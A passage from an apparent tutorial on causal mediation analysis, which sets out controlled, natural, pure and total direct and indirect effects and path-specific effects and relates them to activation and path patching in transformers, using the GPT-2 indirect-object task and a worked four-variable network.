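# Natural direct, indirect and path-specific effects, and what path patching in transformers estimates

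## Causal models, transformers and swapping activations

Causal mediation analysis is the part of causal inference that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the combined effect. Mediation analysis tries to separate the drug's own effect from its effect through the mediator, aspirin.

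For a long time researchers answered such questions with linear equations, in which the effect along a route is a product of coefficients. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and Pearl in 2001, gave definitions that also work when the equations are not linear. Pearl also extended them to effects along any chosen set of paths, and in 2005 Avin, Shpitser and Pearl studied when experiments can recover such effects. In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied the same ideas to language models. The ideas have been used ever since in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which internal computations of a neural network produce its behaviour. Here the mediators are parts of the network, and researchers run the network, swap one internal value for another and observe the output.

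### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and, where there is randomness, from a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the approach to the 1920s and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. For a disease X and a symptom Y, Wright would write

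y = βx + u

where β is a fixed number and u covers every other influence on the symptom. Algebra alone loses the direction of this relationship. As Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out, the same equation rearranges to x = (y − u)/β, which looks as if the symptom produced the disease. Wright therefore drew a graph beside the equations, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The assumptions sit in the arrows that are missing. An arrow from X to Y only allows for an influence, whose size may turn out to be zero, while the absence of an arrow from Y to X is a definite claim that the symptom has no influence on the disease.

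An intervention on X, which Pearl writes do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the disease is an infection and the symptom is a fever. Forcing the temperature down with ice replaces the equation for fever, but fever does not appear in the equation for infection, so the infection stays. A doctor who only observes a low temperature has not intervened, and may well conclude that the patient has no infection.

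Solving the altered equations for Y gives the counterfactual value Y(x), which is the value Y would take if X were x. Pearl writes it as Yₓ(u), where u picks out one unit, meaning a single patient or situation with all its noise terms fixed. Y(x) is a single number for one unit but varies across a population, and a randomised trial estimates its average. The average effect can be very different from the effect on any one unit. If a drug adds a year of life for half the patients and removes a year for the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects every patient.

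Mediation analysis also uses nested counterfactuals, where one counterfactual value is an input to another. Let x* be the reference value of the cause, x the value to compare with it, and M the mediator. Then Y(x*, M(x)) is the outcome when the cause stays at x* but the mediator takes the value it would have had under x. In the drug example, this means withholding the drug from a patient but giving them exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. Neither treating the patient nor leaving them untreated produces that combination. Direct, indirect and path-specific effects are all differences between values of this kind.

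### The transformer as a causal graph

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It returns a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable continuation. Inside the model, each position in the text has a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream starts as an encoding of the token, the embedding. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Each head and MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. The stream at any depth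 is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a rescaling step and a linear map turn this sum into logits. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of the work discussed here, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

A transformer's forward pass is a structural causal model without noise terms. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a network's computation graph is by definition the full causal graph from its input to its output, and that any component or group of components can serve as a mediator. Researchers have to choose how finely to divide the network into nodes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 nodes in their models when they treated whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they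 treated single MLP neurons as nodes. The graph has an edge from each component to every later one, even many layers on, because each output stays in the residual stream's sum and can influence everything computed after it.

The same addition gives every component a bypass, a set of routes from the input to the output that go around it. The stream carries the embedding and the earlier outputs past each head, along with what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues identify one route that runs from the embedding straight to the logits without entering any layer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) adds that the bypass of an attention head includes the other heads in its own layer. Because a head in a transformer is never the only route from input to output, there is always an effect to divide between the routes through it and the routes around it. The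 later layers combine what the head wrote with what went around it, usually in a nonlinear way.

### Swapping activations in the indirect-object task

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is the indirect object, "Mary". You can find it by choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The paper scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49% because the model also gives probability to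 other words, but the logit difference compares only the two names.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) later used the task with the larger GPT-2 Medium, which ranked the right name above the wrong one in every case. Li and Subramani included the task in their 2026 tests of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

To find out which parts of the model produce the answer, an experimenter needs a second prompt. Let the sentence above be the clean prompt, x. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, x*, whose right answer is "John": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The two prompts are otherwise identical. A component that detects that some name should come next therefore has much the same output on both, and swapping that output changes little, however much the model relies on it.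 Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method traces only the difference between the two prompts. A different corruption therefore tests for different components. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated random ones, so that no name appeared twice and the sentence had no single right answer.

Activation patching then takes three steps. In this example, the component of interest is head 9 in layer 9 (both counted from zero), one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to copy a name to the output.

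1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of that head.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, but when the computation reaches the head, discard its output and insert the saved one. Let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
3. Read off the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", and compare it with the corrupted run without the swap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is Y(x) = 3.5 on the clean prompt, Y(x*) = −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and Y(x*, M(x)) = −2 in the patched run. Restoring this one head has then moved the output 1.5 of the 7 units back towards "Mary". The patched run computes the nested counterfactual directly, which a doctor has no way to do for a patient.

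Researchers can also do the reverse and put the head's corrupted output into a clean run. They call this noising, and the first version denoising. Other names for activation patching include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a narrower operation that changes what a component passes along only the chosen routes.

Each pair of prompts is analogous to one patient. Published scores are nearly always averages over many pairs, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such a score as a mean over a population of intervention tests. As in medicine, an average can hide opposing effects, so a head that helps on half the sentences and hurts on the other half can score near zero. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims about averages from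 claims about individual prompts because an average over a set of prompts does not by itself establish what a swap would have done on one particular prompt.

### A network small enough to work by hand

GPT-2 small is too large to check with pencil and paper. The following network has the features that matter and only four variables:

- X is the input: 0 for the corrupted prompt, 1 for the clean one.
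- A = X
- M = 2A
- Y = A + M + A·M

A stands for an early component, M for a later one that takes A as input, and Y for the output score. The graph has arrows from X to A, A to M, A to Y and M to Y. The arrow from A to Y bypasses M, and the product A·M stands in for the nonlinear processing in later layers.

With X = 1, A is 1 and M is 2, so Y(1) = 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. With X = 0, every variable is 0, so Y(0) = 0. Changing the input from corrupted to clean therefore raises the output by 5, and we want to know how much of that increase passes through M.

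If Y were just A + M, without the product term, the split between the two routes would be unambiguous. The arrows would have fixed coefficients of 1 from X to A, 2 from A to M, 1 from M to Y and 1 from A to Y. Path analysis in Wright's tradition multiplies the coefficients along each route. The route through M gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, and the route that bypasses M gives 1 × 1 = 1. These add up to 3, the total change in the simpler network's output.

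When the product is included again, the arrow from M to Y no longer has a coefficient in this sense. A unit increase in M raises Y by 1 + A, which is 1 on the corrupted input and 2 on the clean one. The arrow from A to Y doesn't have one either, since with M held fixed, a unit increase in A raises Y by 1 + M, which is 1 on the corrupted input and 3 on the clean one. With the corrupted values, multiplying the slopes along each route gives 2 through M and 1 directly from A to Y, a total of 3. With the clean values it gives 4 and 3, a total of 7. Neither total equals the true change in Y, which is 5.

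Of the 5 units, A contributes 1 by itself and M contributes 2 by itself. The remaining 2 come from the product of A and M, which is zero unless both are switched on. Those 2 units require both the path through M and the path that bypasses it, so arithmetic alone can't determine which path to credit them to.

Researchers need to define "the effect through M" before measuring it. A procedure's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to measure. Joshi and colleagues define the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly, and they distinguish it from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. The two directions of activation patching have different estimands, although both could be described as measuring the effect through M. Putting the clean value M = 2 into the corrupted run, where A = 0, raises the output from 0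 to 2. Putting the corrupted value M = 0 into the clean run, where A = 1, lowers the output from 5 to 1, a change of 4. Both results are correct and free of sampling error. They differ because the first swap leaves out the product term and so measures the pure indirect effect, while the second counts all of that term and measures the total indirect effect.

Interpretability papers do not always state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed ten well-known papers and found none with a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They picked the ten by hand, and their follow-up on thirty papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full texts. Papers also differ in what they call the "natural indirect effect". Pearl gave that name to the quantity that equals 2 in this network,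 while Vaidvanathan and colleagues, following a convention of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, use it for the quantity that equals 4.

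## Controlled, pure and total effects

One way to define a direct effect is to hold the mediator still. Change the cause from x* to x while keeping the mediator M at a chosen value m. Any change that remains in the outcome must come by a route that avoids M. The size of that change is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

Y(x, m) is the outcome when an experimenter sets both the cause and the mediator. In the small network of the previous section, setting X also sets A, so Y(x, m) = x + m + x·m. The controlled direct effect is (1 + 2m) − m = 1 + m. It is 1 when M is held at its corrupted value of 0, and 3 when M is held at its clean value of 2. The experimenter can also set M to a value that the network would never produce by itself. At M = 10, the controlled direct effect is 11, more than twice the total effect of 5.

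Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and whose treatment works only together with aspirin. If 1 stands for the presence of treatment (X), aspirin (M) and recovery (Y), and 0 for their absence, then M = X and Y = X·M. If a doctor withholds aspirin whether or not the patient is treated, the treatment makes no difference, and the controlled direct effect is 0. If the doctor gives aspirin in both cases, the patient recovers only when treated, and the effect is 1. Robins and Richardson (2010) point out in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that a nonzero controlled direct effect at any level of the mediator means that some causal path from treatment to outcome bypasses the mediator. As the case without aspirin shows, such a path can exist even when the effect is zero at one level.

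### Why there is no controlled indirect effect

Holding a variable fixed blocks any effect that would pass through it. Isolating the indirect effect this way would require fixing a variable on the direct route while leaving the mediated route open, but a direct edge from cause to outcome has no variable on it. In the network, the bypass does contain a variable, A, but M also takes its input from A, so fixing A blocks both routes.

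The obvious substitute is to subtract the controlled direct effect from the total effect. This works without the product term, because the controlled direct effect is then 1 at every value of M, and subtraction gives 2 for the route through M, as path analysis does. With the product term, subtraction gives 5 − (1 + m) = 4 − m, which is 4 at M = 0, 2 at M = 2 and −6 at M = 10. A negative result would suggest that the route through M lowers the output, although raising M increases the output on both inputs.

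Epidemiologists have often used this subtraction. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, tested it on two invented populations with a binary cause, mediator and outcome, for example a cholesterol drug, normal cholesterol a year later and freedom from heart disease. Neither population had confounding, so any failure would come from the method itself.

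In one of the populations, the cause and the mediator did not interact in anyone. The cause produced the outcome in 56.46% of this population, and the controlled direct effect was 37.93% at either level of the mediator. The difference, 18.53%, was exactly the share of people in whom the cause worked through the mediator.

The other population included people in whom the cause and the mediator interact. Its total effect was 46.96%, but the controlled direct effect was 10.10% with the mediator held absent and 56.70% with it held present. Subtracting these from the total effect gave an "indirect effect" of 36.86% or −9.74%. The controlled effect can exceed the total because 13.74% of this population respond to the cause only if the mediator is present, and they never have the mediator unless it is forced on them.

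### Two direct and two indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, took a different approach. Instead of choosing a value for the mediator, they let it take the value it would have had under x or under x*. The input and the mediator can then each be in one of two states, which gives four outcomes. In the network they are:

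| | M as under x* (M = 0) | M as under x (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input x* (A = 0) | Y(x*) = 0 | Y(x*, M(x)) = 2 |
| Input x (A = 1) | Y(x, M(x*)) = 1 | Y(x) = 5 |

The top left and bottom right cells are ordinary runs on the corrupted and clean inputs, and the other two are nested counterfactuals. Moving down a column changes the input while the mediator stays put, so the change is a direct effect. Moving along a row changes only the mediator, so the change is an indirect effect. There are two columns and two rows, and so two effects of each kind:

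| Effect | Definition | Value in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(x) − Y(x*, M(x)) | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)) | 5 − 1 = 4 |

A route's pure effect is its effect while the other route stays at its reference state, and its total effect is its effect when the other route is already switched on. Without interaction, the change would be the same in both columns of the first table, and the same in both rows, so one direct and one indirect effect would be enough. Robins and Greenland needed two of each because a cause and a mediator can act jointly. In Pearl's aspirin patient, both pure effects are 0 because neither the treatment nor the aspirin does anything alone. Both total effects are 1 because removing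 either from the treated patient undoes the recovery.

This also determines which effects can be added together. The patient's total effect is 1, but the two pure effects sum to 0 and the two total ones to 2. In the network the corresponding sums are 3 and 7, the same wrong answers that came earlier from multiplying slopes at the corrupted and at the clean values. To get the right answer, start at Y(x*) in the first table and walk to Y(x) along two sides. Going through the bottom left corner gives

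Y(x) − Y(x*) = [Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*)] + [Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*))] = PDE + TIE

which in the network is 1 + 4 = 5. Going through the top right corner gives PIE + TDE, or 2 + 3 = 5. Each walk uses one pure and one total effect, because whichever route changes second does so with the other already on.

A total effect can be smaller than the corresponding pure effect. Suppose a treatment cures a patient by itself and also prompts them to take aspirin, which would have cured them just as well. Each pure effect is 1, but each total effect is 0 because taking away either remedy leaves the other in place.

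All of these people appear in the population with interactions that Kaufman and colleagues built. In 1% of it, the cause produces the mediator and the outcome depends only on the mediator. Another 15.17% need both the cause and the mediator, like Pearl's patient, and 2% are like the patient whom either remedy would cure. The indirect effect had no single true value in this population. Kaufman and colleagues found that it was 16.17% if one imagined blocking the mediator and 3% if one imagined forcing it on everybody. In Robins and Greenland's terms, the first is the total indirect effect, which counts the 1% and the 15.17%, and the second is the pure indirect effect, which counts the 1% and the 2%.

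### Pearl's natural effects

In 2001 Pearl adopted the pure direct effect and, as Robins and Richardson note, renamed it the natural direct effect. His natural indirect effect is the same as the pure indirect effect. The new name came from his distinction between two kinds of question about a direct effect.

The controlled direct effect is the right quantity for a prescriptive question, which concerns a mediator level that someone intends to impose. For example, a health service deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment wants to know how well the drug works when all patients take a given dose of aspirin, and when none take any. This doesn't depend on how much aspirin the patients would have taken if left alone.

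A descriptive question leaves people's habits as they are. Suppose the drug's manufacturer finds a way to remove the headaches it causes and wants to know whether the drug would still work as well. Some patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in different amounts, so no single level of aspirin describes them all. The manufacturer therefore needs the natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect when each patient's aspirin intake stays at the level it would have without the drug. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would be different, because people also get headaches for other reasons. Changing the drug removes only the arrow from treatment to headache, so headaches can still vary.

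The natural direct effect for Pearl's aspirin patient is 0, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated. The controlled direct effect with aspirin present is 1. Both values are correct, but they would lead to different decisions about the drug.

Pearl's definition isolates the indirect effect, which no controlled effect could do, by holding the direct edge's input fixed so that the edge stays in the model but transmits no change. In his business examples, a firm that wants to know whether to conceal a decision from a competitor is asking about the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. A firm that wants to bluff a competitor into believing it has made a decision is asking about the natural indirect effect, since only the reaction occurs.

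The hiring example comes from discrimination law, where a US appeals court held in 1996 that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or other protected group, and all else had been equal. Let X be an applicant's sex, M their qualifications and Y the hiring decision, with men as the reference x*. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men. If a law prevented employers from learning an applicant's sex, any remaining difference in hiring would have to come through qualifications. Pearl suggests using the indirect effect, estimated from data gathered before the law, to predict the size of that difference.

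Some epidemiologists doubt that such predictions are much use. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, consider hormone replacement therapy, which brings women under closer medical supervision and so leads to more mammograms and more detected breast cancer. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it can't give each untreated woman exactly the mammograms she would have had on the therapy. Naimi et al. recommend controlled direct effects instead. They argue that even in examples like the improved drug, explaining in detail how to disable an arrow means adding a new variable to the path and fixing it, which is a controlled direct effect in a larger model. Robins and Richardson also show that a pure direct effect can correspond to an ordinary intervention in an expanded graph.

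This objection concerns what people can do to patients, so it does not carry over to activation patching.

### Reversing the comparison

Pearl's Theorem 3 connects the effects of going from x* to x with those of going back. Write PIE(x* → x) for the pure indirect effect with x* as the reference, and likewise for the other effects. By definition,

TIE(x* → x) = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*))

Now make x the reference and x* the new value. Exchanging the two symbols in the definition of the pure indirect effect gives

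PIE(x → x*) = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x)

The right-hand sides contain the same two terms in opposite order, so

TIE(x* → x) = −PIE(x → x*)

The same exchange shows that TDE(x* → x) = −PDE(x → x*). Substituting these into the two sums above gives the theorem as Pearl wrote it, in terms of pure effects alone:

Total effect = PDE(x* → x) − PIE(x → x*)
Total effect = PIE(x* → x) − PDE(x → x*)

In the network, PIE(x → x*) is 1 − 5 = −4, so the first equation becomes 5 = 1 − (−4) and the second becomes 5 = 2 − (−3). In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the minus signs cancel and the pure direct and pure indirect effects add up to the total effect. Wright's path analysis therefore did not need separate pure and total versions of the direct and indirect effects.

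The choice of reference therefore affects the answer. A woman who sues an employer wants to know what would have happened to her, with her own qualifications, had she been a man. With men as the reference, this is the total direct effect, which compares Y(x) with Y(x*, M(x)). Pearl's version starts from men with men's qualifications and gives the pure direct effect. The two could differ a great deal if employers penalise women only in jobs that demand a qualification held mostly by women. Noising and denoising likewise make comparisons from opposite starting points.

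### One name for two quantities

The theorem helps to explain why people use "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total indirect effect. The statistics package SAS prints a "natural indirect" effect that includes the interaction, unlike Pearl's. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* uses the term the same way as SAS. If the share mediated is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect, M mediates 40% of the effect in the network under Pearl's definition and 80% under SAS's.

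The meaning of "natural direct effect" varies too. Course slides from the University of Washington include a sum in which it means the total direct effect, which is 3 in the network, whereas Pearl's natural direct effect is 1. According to the slides, both terms also have alternative definitions. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by writing "pure natural" and "total natural" in full. When a paper uses the short names, the safest check is its formula for the indirect effect. If the input stays at the reference value in both terms of the formula, the indirect effect is pure.

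### Where the interaction belongs

The two ways of splitting the total effect differ only in where they put one quantity. As De Stavola (2014), in *Multiple Mediators*, sets out, VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and a third term, the mediated interaction:

Mediated interaction = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x)) + Y(x*)

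In the network, the mediated interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. The pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction add up to the total effect, 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The mediated interaction also equals the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect (4 − 2), and the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect (3 − 1). Adding it to the pure indirect effect therefore splits the total effect into 1 direct and 4 indirect, while adding it to the pure direct effect gives 3 direct and 2 indirect.

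Mediated interaction arguably belongs to neither route. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so both pure effects are zero and the whole benefit is mediated interaction. Crediting it to the proteins or to the drug's direct action would be arbitrary. The formula favours neither, since exchanging the roles of input and mediator swaps its two middle terms and leaves the result unchanged.

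The four terms of the mediated interaction cancel if the cause leaves the mediator unchanged, so that M(x) = M(x*), which is an argument for counting the interaction as mediated. They also cancel if the cause has no effect except through the mediator, so the same argument would justify counting the interaction as direct. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* counts it as mediated and calculates the percentage mediated from the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction.

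It is better to choose a split based on the question one wants to answer. The total indirect effect, 4, is how much of the clean output would disappear if M stopped responding to the input. It includes the product term, which would disappear too. The pure indirect effect, 2, is how much M's response could achieve without any help from the bypass. The total direct effect, 3, is how much would disappear if the bypass stopped responding. The losses from disabling each route add up to 7, more than the 5 units available to lose, so they cannot be treated as shares of a whole.

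Reporting the mediated interaction separately avoids having to choose whether to count it in the direct or the indirect effect, but the separate term is harder to explain. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* notes that the term has no easy clinical meaning and proposes one using three hypothetical cases.

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, from 2014, goes further and divides the pure direct effect as well. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general form, in which the analyst picks a fixed level m of the mediator:

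Total effect = CDE(m) + reference interaction + mediated interaction + PIE

The reference interaction, PDE − CDE(m), is the change in the direct effect when the mediator moves from the chosen level m to the level it would have without the cause. VanderWeele divides the total effect into four parts: one due to neither mediation nor interaction, one due to interaction alone, one due to both, and one due to mediation alone.

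Two patients illustrate the purpose of the extra term. Both recover only if they have both the treatment and aspirin. Pearl's patient takes aspirin because of the treatment, while the other takes it every day regardless. With m set to no aspirin, the treatment's effect on Pearl's patient is all mediated interaction. Its effect on the daily user is all reference interaction, because the treatment works only with aspirin but doesn't cause the patient to take it.

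In the network, the result depends partly on the level chosen:

| Component | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 1 | 3 |
| Reference interaction | 0 | −2 |
| Mediated interaction | 2 | 2 |
| Pure indirect effect | 2 | 2 |
| Total effect | 5 | 5 |

The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect do not depend on m. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction do, but their sum stays the same. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* includes both interaction terms in the share due to interaction, so the mediated interaction counts towards both that share and the percentage mediated. At m = 0, the network's effect is 80% mediated and 40% due to interaction. At m = 2, it is still 80% mediated, but the share due to interaction is zero, although the product term in the equation for Y has not changed.

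## Path-specific effects

The pure direct and indirect effects divide the routes from cause to outcome into those that pass through the mediator and those that go around it, but some questions concern a smaller group of routes. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, discuss a job-training study that invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of job-search tips. The workshops may raise people's confidence, which may improve their mental health directly or by helping them find work. The workshops may also help people find work in other ways. A researcher might want only the part of the effect that runs through finding work but not through a change in confidence. This is a path-specific effect, which is the effect of changing the input along selected paths while all other paths carry their reference values.

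### From fixing variables to switching off paths

Pearl introduced these effects with a graph in which X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. Three paths lead from X to Y:

- X → Z → W → Y
- X → Z → Y
- X → W → Y

We cannot isolate the effect along the first path by holding variables constant. Holding Z or W constant blocks that path, and letting both vary leaves the other two paths open as well.

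Pearl's solution is to hold some of the inputs to each equation constant. Z is an input to the equations for W and Y. If Z changes in the equation for W but stays at its reference value in the equation for Y, the arrow from Z to Y is switched off and the arrow from Z to W still works. The do operator cannot express this because it sets a variable to the same value in every equation that uses it. Pearl suggests that selecting the inputs of causal mechanisms is more fundamental to causation than setting their outputs.

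His Definition 8 applies this to any set of paths. Let g be the set of edges in the selected paths, and take a single unit with noise terms u.

1. Split the parents of each variable into two groups. A parent is active if its arrow into that variable belongs to g, and inactive if it does not.
2. Solve the original model with X = x* and record the value of every inactive parent.
3. Replace each equation f(active parents, inactive parents, u) with a new one, f(active parents, recorded values, u). The recorded values are now constants, so only the active parents can transmit a change.
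4. Calculate the total effect in this modified model, which is the change in Y when X goes from x* to x.

When X = x*, the modified model gives the same results as the original, because the active parents also have their reference values. The effect is therefore the modified model's output under x minus the original model's Y(x*).

For the path X → Z → W → Y, the equations change as follows, where z* is the value of Z under x*:

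| Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|
| z = f_Z(x, u_Z) | z = f_Z(x, u_Z) |
| w = f_W(z, x, u_W) | w = f_W(z, x*, u_W) |
| y = f_Y(z, w, u_Y) | y = f_Y(z*, w, u_Y) |

The first line stays the same because the arrow from X to Z is on the selected path. In the second line, W takes the new value of Z but the old value of X, which switches off X → W → Y. In the third line, Y takes the new value of W but the old value of Z, which switches off X → Z → Y. Substituting each line into the next gives the effect:

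f_Y(z*, f_W(f_Z(x, u_Z), x*, u_W), u_Y) − Y(x*)

Z appears in this formula with two values, f_Z(x, u_Z) inside the equation for W and z* in the equation for Y.

### Direct and indirect effects as special cases

In the usual graph with one mediator, X affects M and Y, and M affects Y. If g contains only the edge X → Y, then M is an inactive parent of Y and stays at M(x*). The effect is Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*), the pure direct effect. If g instead contains only X → M and M → Y, then X is an inactive parent of Y and stays at x*. The effect is Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*), the pure indirect effect.

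Definition 8 yields the pure effects because it keeps every unselected path at its reference value. Total versions exist as well. In the job-training study, let L be confidence, M employment and Y mental health. With only the path X → M → Y active, the outcome is

Y(x*, L(x*), M(x, L(x*)))

This nested counterfactual is the mental health a person would have with the booklet and the confidence that goes with it, but with the job status they would have had if the workshop had affected their job search without affecting their confidence. Subtracting Y(x*) from it gives the pure effect along the path. Subtracting the nested counterfactual from Y(x) gives what Steen and Vansteelandt call the total path-specific effect along all the other paths. The two effects add up to the total effect of the workshop, as PIE and TDE do with one mediator.

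### Blocked edges in the AZT example

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) restated the definition and named g the effect subgraph. It calls the remaining edges blocked, although a blocked edge still carries the value it would have under x*. It also proved that any effect defined through a modified model can be rewritten as a statement about counterfactuals in the original model, as in the formula for the job-training study.

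Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In the model it can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may take antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers. That gives eight edges and four paths:

- AZT → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → survival
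- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
- AZT → headache → painkillers → survival

Different questions about the drug call for different blocked edges:

| Question | Blocked edges |
|---|---|
| How would AZT affect survival if it had no side effects? | AZT → pneumonia, AZT → headache |
| How do the side effects alone affect survival? | AZT → survival |
| How would AZT affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it? | antibiotics → survival |
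| What if the same were true of painkillers? | painkillers → survival |

The first two are the pure direct and pure indirect effects when all the side effects and their treatments are treated as mediators. Avin and colleagues say that direct and indirect effects cannot express the third, which is true if "direct" means the single edge from AZT to survival. But if antibiotics are treated as the only mediator, the third is also the pure direct effect, Survival(x, B(x*)) − Survival(x*), where B is antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues propose comparing it with the total effect to study how antibiotics and AZT interact. The difference between the two is the total indirect effect through antibiotics, which includes the pure indirect effect as well as the interaction.

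### Moving and removing blocks

Different sets of blocked edges can define the same effect. Avin and colleagues give two rules for changing the set without changing the effect.

The first rule moves blocks towards the cause. If all the edges out of a variable are blocked, the rule unblocks them and blocks all the edges into it instead. Before the change, every later equation uses the variable's reference value, whatever its actual value is. After the change, the variable itself has its reference value, so the later equations still use the same number.

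In the AZT graph, the only edge out of painkillers goes to survival, so blocking it is equivalent to blocking headache → painkillers. That is the only edge out of headache, so blocking it is in turn equivalent to blocking AZT → headache. Keeping painkiller use at the level it would have without AZT therefore has the same effect on survival as preventing AZT from causing headaches.

The second rule removes redundant blocks. A blocked edge can be unblocked if every path from the cause to the outcome through that edge has another block further upstream, because no change can then reach the edge and it carries its reference value anyway. For example, Definition 8 with g = {AZT → survival} blocks the other seven edges. The blocks on AZT → pneumonia and AZT → headache make the other five redundant, which leaves the two blocks in the table.

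Applying the rules repeatedly always leads to a point where neither rule applies. Sometimes all the remaining blocks are then on edges that leave the cause. The block on antibiotics → survival cannot be moved that far. It moves back to pneumonia → antibiotics and stops there, because pneumonia also has an edge to survival that must stay active. Pneumonia therefore has to take its value under AZT for one edge and its value without AZT for the other. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness.

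### One path at a time in the small network

The network with A = X, M = 2A and Y = A + M + A·M has two paths, X → A → M → Y and X → A → Y. They share the edge X → A and separate at A.

To select the first path, block A → Y. With X = 1, A is 1 and M is 2. The equation for Y uses the new M but the old A, which is 0, so Y = 0 + 2 + 0·2 = 2. To select the second path, block A → M and M → Y. The equation for Y now uses the new A and the old M, which is also 0, so Y = 1 + 0 + 1·0 = 1. All four possible selections are:

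| Active paths | A in the equation for M | A in the equation for Y | M in the equation for Y | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X → A → M → Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X → A → Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The single-path effects, 2 and 1, are the pure indirect and pure direct effects from before. They add up to 3, not the total effect of 5, because they leave out the mediated interaction. Even a complete list of single-path effects can therefore leave out much of what a network does.

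Activating the paths one after another makes their contributions add up to the whole effect, just as pairing a pure effect with a total one does. If the paths interact, a path's share depends on its place in the order. Two paths have only two possible orders, but the four paths in the AZT model have 24.

### A pair of paths that no effect subgraph isolates

Definition 8 specifies paths by their edges. A path is active if and only if all its edges are in g, so a path can be active even if nobody selected it.

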